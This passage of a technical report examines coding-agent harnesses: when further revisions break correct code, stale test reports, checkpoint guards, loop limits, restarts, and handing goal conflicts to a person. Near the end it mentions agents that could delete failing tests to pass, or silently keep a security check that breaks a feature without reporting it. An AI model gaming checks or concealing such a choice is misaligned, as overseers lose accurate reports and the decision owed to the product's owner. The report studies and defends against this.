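*q*′ = *q*(1 − β) + (1 − *q*)α,

and the change is

*q*′ − *q* = (1 − *q*)α − *q*β.

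This is negative when *q*(α + β) > α, which means that another revision lowers the expected correctness when

*q* > α / (α + β).

The better the code already is, the less a revision can repair and the more it can break.

To see how often this happens, the researchers took 30 short Python functions with bugs and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with 7 billion parameters, revise each one three times, even if it was already correct. They repeated this five times per function for each of six kinds of feedback. With detailed, up-to-date test reports, the 150 runs went as follows:

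| After revision | Correct now | Correct at some point so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 85.3% |

In total, 24 runs produced a correct function at some point but ended with an incorrect one. A benchmark that counted a run as solved if any version was correct would show steady improvement here, even though the user gets the last version.

The percentages are enough to work the formula for the second revision. After the first, 123 functions were correct and 27 were not. The second revision repaired four of the 27, so α is 0.148, and broke 26 of the 123, so β is 0.211. The threshold is 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.211), or about 41%. At 82%, the code was far above it, and the formula gives the observed drop of about 15 points:

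0.18 × 0.148 − 0.82 × 0.211 = −0.147.

The threshold changes during a run. The first revision repaired 82% of the functions, but the second repaired only 15% of the rest, presumably because they were harder. A developer who measured α on first attempts and used that value throughout would let agents revise for too long.

The kind of feedback also matters. When the reports showed only whether the tests had passed, the share of correct functions barely changed, at 70.0%, 70.0% and 72.0%. Detailed reports led to more repairs in the first round and more damage in the second.

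Forcing a model to revise correct code is also artificial. In a follow-up experiment, the same model could return the code unchanged. With detailed, current reports, it repaired 113 of 135 incorrect functions and broke five of 135 correct ones, which puts the threshold at 113/118, or 96%. In all five of those failures, the model replied that it was done but included no code, which the experiment counted as a broken program. A harness that treated such a reply as "keep the current version" would have avoided all five. With β at zero, another revision can't lower expected correctness, although it still costs money.

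### Old test reports that revive fixed bugs

The follow-up also tested what happens when a report describes an earlier version of the code. For 27 of the functions, Gao and colleagues saved one correct and one incorrect version. They then gave a model the correct version together with different kinds of text, five times per function. The table shows how many of the 135 correct functions each model broke:

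| Text supplied with the correct function | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed report on the current version | 5 | 4 |
| Detailed report on the incorrect version | 12 | 34 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| Notice that no report was available | 0 | 10 |

The 14-billion-parameter model broke 34 functions when given old reports and four when given current ones. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 37) and remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the smaller model, the difference could be due to chance. The larger model also broke 17 functions when given neutral text, so part of the damage may come from any long passage that the model could take as a reason to edit.

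One function encrypts text by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, 4 in the correct version and 12 in the incorrect one. After reading the old report, the smaller model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five trials. The report's expected outputs were right, but the failures it listed came from code that no longer existed. The larger model didn't make this mistake, though it broke other functions that the smaller one had left alone.

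With a current report, the larger model repaired 120 of 135 incorrect functions. If the code has a 90% chance of being correct, the formula puts that chance at 96% after another revision with a current report and 76% after one with an old report. The 76% figure assumes that the model would still repair incorrect code at the same rate, which the study didn't measure.

Coding agents can easily come across old reports. The history may contain one from before the latest edit, or a slow test run may finish after the agent has changed the code. In the download example, the report on revision 1 shows that the function refused `reports/june.pdf`. If the agent mistakes it for a report on the careful patch, it may delete the folder check and reopen the hole.

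The harness can prevent this by storing a hash of the code with every test report. If the hash doesn't match the current code, the harness reruns the tests before it lets the agent revise. When Gao and colleagues applied this check to the recorded trials, it caught all 12 losses with the smaller model and all 34 with the larger one. This result was inevitable because every old report had the wrong hash. The check would not catch damage from neutral text or from misreading a current report, so a checkpoint is still useful for those cases.

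### A guarded harness that lost nothing but repaired less

The harness needs a reliable way to check a version before saving it as a checkpoint. Gao and colleagues replayed 900 forced-revision runs under different acceptance rules. When the harness accepted the first version that the model declared finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were incorrect. Also requiring the visible tests to pass cut the share of incorrect programs to 2.4%.

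The researchers then combined the protections in a new experiment. The guarded harness matched reports to the current code, treated "no change" as a valid reply, and replaced its checkpoint only with a patch that passed an extra set of tests. The ordinary harness accepted every patch it could read. Qwen2.5-7B had three steps per run and began with either a correct or an incorrect version of one of the 27 functions:

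| Result | Ordinary harness | Guarded harness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct functions that were still correct at the end | 122 of 135 | 135 of 135 |
| Incorrect functions repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Runs accepted as finished with correct code | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |
| Runs accepted as finished with incorrect code | 1 of 270 | 0 of 270 |

No losses occurred with the guard, but all 13 losses with the ordinary harness came from three functions, so the difference could be chance. The guard also led to seven fewer repairs, which could be chance too, but the drop fits the weakness described above, since a strict check can discard a partial repair that the model might have completed.

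Before the experiment, the researchers set two conditions, both required for success. The guarded harness had to accept fewer incorrect programs than the baseline, and the data had to rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in correct, finished programs. The harness met neither condition. It accepted no incorrect programs and the baseline accepted one, a difference too small to establish an improvement. The loss of correct, finished programs was 3.0 points, but the confidence interval allowed for a loss of 8.5.

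Whether the guard is worthwhile depends on how often the code is already correct. If the figures are taken at face value, the guard saves 13 of every 135 correct programs and gives up seven repairs for every 135 incorrect ones. It therefore leaves more correct programs overall if more than 7/20, or 35%, are correct at the start. This makes a guard more suitable for an agent that closes a security hole in a working application than for one that writes a new program from scratch, which has much less working code to protect in its early revisions.

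### Weak results in whole repositories

The same researchers tried the guard on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects. Each of four models made 288 runs, half of them with the guard. A run allowed at most 15 actions and three revisions. The counts below show how many runs ended with the harness accepting a patch as finished:

| Model | Without the guard (144 runs) | With the guard (144 runs) |
|---|---|---|
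| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 correct, 4 incorrect | None |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3 correct, 0 incorrect | 3 correct, 6 incorrect |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | None | 6 correct, 0 incorrect |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | None | 4 correct, 0 incorrect |

Only 27 of 1,152 runs produced an accepted patch, too few to show whether the guard helps. Most of the others ran out of actions. For Qwen2.5-14B, the guard blocked four wrong patches and the only correct one. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it accepted six wrong patches because they passed its tests. The last two models gained partly because the harness could accept a checkpoint as finished by its own rule when the guard was on, whereas without the guard the agent had to submit the patch.

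Two experiments with Devstral, of 576 runs each, also found no reliable effects. The first switched the parts of the guard on and off separately. The largest apparent benefit, about six percentage points more correct completions, came from a final recheck of the code before acceptance, but only four tasks contributed to it. The second varied the limit on revisions from one to eight, which made no clear difference because the agents rarely proposed enough patches to reach the limit.

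Gao and colleagues later released StateSeal, a program that enforces these rules around an existing agent. It passes all 35 of its fault tests, which include old reports, malformed replies and attempts to overwrite a checkpoint with worse code. These tests confirm that the program follows the rules, but they don't measure whether agents fix more bugs with it.

The single-function experiments used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and functions from HumanEval, a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training. Current coding agents finish far more repository tasks than the four models in the table. Repeating the repository experiment with current agents would give the guard enough patches to accept or reject, and would show whether its extra caution still reduces the number of repairs.

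## Deciding whether to continue, restart, stop or ask a person

Checkpoints protect the code, but an agent that keeps proposing the same two patches still uses up its budget. After an alarm, the harness can let the run continue, restart the task with a fresh agent, stop and deliver the best version so far, or ask a person.

Continuing takes more steps, and each step resends a longer history. Restarting discards some or all of what the agent has learned, so the new attempt has to find the relevant files again. Stopping uses no more steps or tokens but gives up any chance that the run will succeed. Asking a person uses few tokens but takes their attention, and an agent that runs overnight may wait until morning for the answer.

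### A limit on every path that can repeat

Alarms can fail, so the harness also needs hard limits that end a run whatever the monitor reports. The 47 projects mentioned at the start of this report, in which *When Agents Do Not Stop* confirmed loops without an effective limit, show how easily developers leave a gap. The study covered Python projects that use language-model agents of all kinds, not only coding agents. Its tool, IAL-Scan, reads a project's source code without running it:

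1. It translates the code into a common description of loops, model calls, tool calls, growing histories and limits. This step includes the hidden loops that eight popular agent frameworks create.
2. It finds every path by which execution can return to an earlier point.
3. It keeps the paths that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or lengthen the history, and drops those that an effective limit covers.
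4. A language model filters out harmless cases, and the researchers check the rest by hand.

Of 6,549 projects, 264 contained at least one suspicious path after step 3. The model cut 340 suspicious paths to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them. The confirmed cases affect only 0.7% of the projects, but the tool misses some. The researchers found seven more by checking the extra alarms that Codex and a plain language model had raised on the same 264 projects. The study identifies programs that could loop without end but doesn't measure how often they do.

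None of the 68 paths had a strong limit. The most common types were retries (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). Many had an exit that depended on the model. For example, in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, whenever the model returns an empty reply, the program adds "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. If the model kept returning empty replies, the loop would continue, with a longer prompt each time.

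A limit also has to cover whatever repeats, including restarts. Suppose a harness allows an agent 50 turns and restarts it whenever a security scan fails. The cap ends each attempt, but nothing limits the number of attempts. Restarts therefore need their own cap, and the whole run needs a total budget. In its description of TokenOps, a system for controlling the cost of agents, Microsoft similarly says that many cost controls check one model request at a time, while a run can include many requests, retries and helper agents.

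The agent's own forecast of its token use can't replace such a budget. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, leading models systematically underestimate how many tokens they will need, and the correlation between their predictions and their actual use was at most 0.39.

### Why a cold restart rarely beats continuing

A cold restart gives a new agent the original task and nothing from the old attempt. When an agent is stuck, starting over may avoid the mistake that trapped the old attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this idea on their collection of 147,002 recorded runs, which covers four combinations of model and harness and includes repeated attempts at many tasks.

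The decision point was 20,000 tokens. In the largest of the four sets, 88% of the runs still active then had already run a test, and 33% had edited code. But neither counts of the agent's actions nor a small language model trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts predicted which attempts at the same task would succeed. In the largest set, the AUC of the action counts rose from about 0.50 to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but only 23% of the runs were still active by 60,000.

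The researchers then simulated restarts by replacing a stopped run with another recorded attempt at the same task. Both attempts shared one token limit. For example, if the limit was 75,000 tokens and the stopped run had used 20,000, the replacement had 55,000 left. A replacement that needed 60,000 to solve the task counted as a failure, although it would have succeeded as a first attempt.

The table shows the share of tasks solved under this limit when the simulation restarted half of the active runs. It chose them either by their low predicted chance of success or at random:

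| Harness and model | Continue | Restart by prediction | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5-122B | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-122B | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |

Predictions beat random choice in the last two rows, even if they don't separate good attempts from bad ones, because they again identify hard tasks. Restarting loses little on those tasks, since the run would probably have failed anyway. In the last row, the choice of tasks accounts for about 1.75 points of the advantage and the choice of attempts for only about 0.24. A developer who compared the two restart methods and left out the first column would conclude that the monitor worked.

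Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the simulation with four token limits and seven restart thresholds, which gives 224 configurations across the four sets and two restart methods. In 216 of them, continuing did at least as well as restarting on both tasks solved and tokens used, and better on at least one. Seven were ties. In the remaining configuration, restarting solved 0.003 percentage points more tasks but used 376 more tokens per run.

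A short argument explains most of this. Let *S*(*x*) be the chance that a fresh attempt solves the task within *x* tokens. If the total limit is *B* and the harness restarts after *b* tokens, the new attempt succeeds with probability *S*(*B* − *b*). When nothing is known about how the current attempt is going, and few runs end before *b*, its chance is about *S*(*B*). A larger budget can't make success less likely, so

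*S*(*B* − *b*) ≤ *S*(*B*).

A restart can therefore help only if the harness has evidence that the current run's chance of success is below *S*(*B* − *b*). Three switches between the same two goals might be such evidence, but the study didn't test this because its predictions were based on general signs of progress early in a run.

### Restarting with the old edits

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* reports a better result from making the old agent's edits available after a restart. When the small monitor described earlier raises an alarm, Wang and colleagues start a new agent with the same model, a fresh budget and no history. The new agent can inspect the old agent's edits and switch them on or off. The edits start switched off, and the prompt describes them as unverified.

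After an alarm, the system lets the old agent continue until it has made its next edit and then gone five steps without another, because it may be halfway through a change. Stopping the agent immediately lost more than twice as many runs that would have succeeded.

With the monitor set to stop about a quarter of the successful runs, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%. A cold restart after the same alarms reached 66.8%. The published percentages translate into these counts for 500 test runs, of which the monitor stopped 194:

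| Result | Edits offered | Cold restart |
|---|---|---|
| Failures turned into successes, out of 114 | 33 | 23 |
| Successes turned into failures, out of 80 | 7 | 22 |
| Net gain in solved runs | 26 | 1 |
| Extra tokens | 43.8% | 18.2% |

More than half of the advantage comes from limiting the damage of false alarms. If the old agent was close to a solution, the new one can pick up its patch, whereas after a cold restart it has to find the solution again. The edits helped less with the other two models, raising the success rate by 3.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 3.0 points for Gemma 4 31B, compared with 1.6 and 1.4 points for cold restarts.

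Cold restarts did not clearly help in either study. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the replacement run had a full new budget and roughly broke even on solved tasks for Qwen3.6-27B. In the simulation by Srinivasan and colleagues, the replacement had only the remaining budget, and the result was a net loss. The gain of 5.2 points depends on both the saved edits and the extra budget, and each additional success took about as many tokens as eight average runs. Neither study shows whether a restart with saved edits would beat an uninterrupted run with the same total token budget.

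Neither study looked separately at runs that were already alternating, and saved edits may help less in those runs. After revision 3 in the download example, the old agent's edits consist of the slash check. A new agent could switch them on, see the functional test fail and switch them off again, repeating the loop. For such runs, it makes more sense to offer the best patch for each goal, together with both tests, although no experiment has tested this yet.

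Wang and colleagues decided against giving the new agent a written summary, because they noticed that summaries tied it to the old agent's faulty reasoning. Test results carry less of this risk because they record what the code did, not why the agent wrote it.

### Stopping after the agent has succeeded

Some runs should end because the work is finished. *Termination Lag* measured how long agents continue after finishing the work. The researchers saved the code after every step and later ran each distinct version through the benchmark's tests, which the agents never saw.

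Among runs that produced a correct patch at some point, the agent's first edit to the source code was already correct in 38% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The agents kept working after their first correct patch, and in the four main settings this later work made up a median of 35% to 60% of a successful run. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct patch by step 9 and continued for another ten steps.

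Much of this work is reasonable, since an agent that can't see the final tests has to check for itself that its patch is right. Running tests and other checks took up 48% to 63% of the later steps, and new edits usually took up 6% or less. But edits at this stage can break a correct patch. With the model Laguna-XS.2 on tasks in nine programming languages, 31% of the runs that had reached a correct patch broke it and then repaired it, and another 8% broke it and ended with an incorrect one. The study doesn't record whether two goals were in conflict in those runs.

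A harness that already tests both goals can save a checkpoint as soon as both tests pass. Stopping the run at that point is risky because both tests can miss a flaw, as they did when `download` exposed `/etc/passwd`. A sensible compromise is to give the agent a few more steps to check the patch, but require a new failing test before it changes the patch.

### One redirect, then a stop

TokenEconomizer combines several of these choices in a fixed order. Microsoft Research's *Helping AI coding agents work smarter, for less* (2026) describes it as an open-source plugin that uses experience from past sessions to lower costs.

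In 60 ordinary runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the ten failures (17% of runs) accounted for 32% of the spending, so stopping failures early looks worthwhile. But a repeated error is a poor reason to stop, because a rule that ended every run at its first repeated error would have stopped 36 of the 50 successes along with nine of the ten failures.

As *TokenEconomizer* explains, the controller therefore takes several steps before it ends a run:

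1. It sets a turn budget for each code repository, based on earlier successful runs there. If 90% of them took at most 24 turns, the budget is 30, which is 25% more.
2. After every tool call, rules look for repeated errors, many errors or a run that has exceeded its budget.
3. If a rule fires, a model reads a digest of the recent actions. If it is at least 70% confident that the agent is stuck, the controller sends the agent a short message that describes the repeated pattern and suggests a different next step.
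4. If the pattern returns and the model again concludes that the agent is stuck, the controller ends the run.

There is also a forced stop at 2.5 times the turn budget, which the model can't overrule. It applies only if the run also shows heavy editing, at least six errors and repeated failures, so a long run that is going well can continue.

In one task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the agent had edited the same file 11 times without running a test. After receiving the message about this, it ran the tests and finished on turn 31, compared with 42 turns without the controller. In a task from the data library xarray, the controller stopped the run at turn 25. The run without the controller had also failed, seven turns later.

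Used without the plugin's other features, this procedure cut costs modestly, by an average of 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The success rate rose by 1.5 points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus, so there is no clear sign that the procedure helps agents solve more tasks. The plugin's overall savings of 18% to 31% came mainly from removing unused tools and giving the agent useful facts about the repository.

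In the published experiments, step 4 ends the run without asking anyone. The agent couldn't ask either, because the plugin had removed Claude Code's tool for asking the user questions, which was sensible in a benchmark with nobody there to answer. In a real project, the developer should keep the tool and also have the harness contact a person at step 4, so that getting help doesn't depend on the agent noticing that it is stuck.

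### The download example with seven revisions left

When the alarm goes off after revision 3, no version passes both tests, so there is no correct patch for another revision to break. The rule for when another revision does harm therefore sets no limit, and the decision depends on whether seven more revisions are worth their cost.

The table uses the same invented values of *p* as before and shows the chance that at least one further revision satisfies both goals:

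| Chance *p* per revision | Success within 7 more revisions | Success within 14 more revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 79% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 51% |
| 0 (contradictory goals) | 0% | 0% |

Stopping now forfeits the chance in the middle column. The harness doesn't know which row applies, but it can weigh them. If all three were equally likely at the start, their probabilities after three failed revisions are 22%, 36% and 42%. The overall chance of success is then

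0.22 × 0.79 + 0.36 × 0.30 + 0.42 × 0 ≈ 0.28.

Continuing would take about six revisions on average, since the agent stops when it succeeds. This works out to about 21 revisions per success. At 20 cents per revision, continuing unchanged is worthwhile only if a working patch is worth more than about $4.30. In most professional work it is worth more than that, so cost alone rarely justifies stopping at this point. But the harness can improve the odds of success before paying for more revisions.

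Changing the feedback may help more than extending the budget. If the message with both tests raised *p* from 0.05 to 0.2, the chance of success would rise from 30% to 79%, while doubling the remaining budget would raise it only to 51%. The real effect of the message is unknown, but trying it takes almost no effort.

The message should go out only after an alarm, because regular advice can lower a stronger model's success rate. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SWE-PRM's regular advice, written by Claude Sonnet 4, raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%.

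**The agent can check whether the goals are compatible** by comparing the two tests. If it finds a contradiction, it can stop at once and skip all seven revisions. If a reliable check rules out a contradiction, the overall chance of success rises from 28% to 48%, because the third row no longer applies.

Compatible tests don't guarantee that a useful patch exists. A function that returns `reports/june.pdf` and rejects everything else would pass both tests without being useful.

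The harness should ask a person before the revision budget runs out, because an answer is of little use if the agent has no revisions left to act on it. With seven revisions left, the harness could allow four after the message and keep three in reserve. If the message has raised *p* to 0.2, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the four succeeds. If all four fail, the harness asks a person, and the agent can use the remaining three to act on the reply.

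A restart is appropriate when the goals seem compatible, the agent ignores the message and nobody is available to ask. The new agent should get the original draft, both tests and the best patch for each goal, and stay within the three remaining revisions. A high failure score from a monitor such as StopLoss does not by itself justify a restart.

### What to hand over to a person

In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues observed 19 developers working with an agent on 33 open issues. They note that coding agents still have trouble with complex and ambiguous tasks, so many agents let developers take part in the work. A conflict between goals is one such ambiguity, and more computation can't resolve it if the specification doesn't establish which goal matters more.

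The agent shouldn't settle a conflict between goals alone. An agent that favours security, as some did in the experiments on conflicting instructions, might keep the security check and never mention that it had broken a feature. The product's owner should make that choice, even if they might agree with the agent.

Someone who hasn't followed the run needs both failing tests, the best patch for each goal, a short list of what the agent has tried, and one question to answer. The latest patch alone isn't enough, because it may be the agent's fifth version of the slash check.

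Under the changed specification, where old web pages link to a logo outside the permitted folder, the handover could look like this:

> Should `download` return `../shared/logo.png`? The functional test requires the file because old pages link to it, but the security test requires an error because the file is outside `/srv/files`. No patch can pass both tests without gaming them. **Patch A** refuses every file outside the folder, so it passes the security test but breaks the old links. **Patch B** makes an exception for the logo, so it passes the functional test and still refuses `../config`, but it fails the security test on the logo alone. The agent also tried rejecting every slash, which blocked `reports/june.pdf`, and removing the check, which exposed `../config`. If `download` should return the logo, you can accept B and remove the logo from the security test's list of attacks. If not,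 you can accept A and remove the logo from the functional test.

The owner can answer in one word, and either answer leads to a finished patch without another revision. Patch B also shows why the harness should keep the best version for each goal. The original draft returns the logo too, but it exposes every other file the application can read on the server.

The person should change the test, or at least approve the change, because an agent allowed to edit tests can end any conflict by deleting the failing test.

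Teams can settle some conflicts in advance with a standing rule, such as "never return a file outside `/srv/files`, even if an old link breaks". The harness should store the rule outside the agent's history so that it survives compaction. Teams also need a rule for questions that nobody answers. For a public web server, the harness could save both patches, leave the live version unchanged and end the run. If the live version already has the security hole, leaving it unchanged is risky, and the team may prefer to deploy patch A until someone replies.
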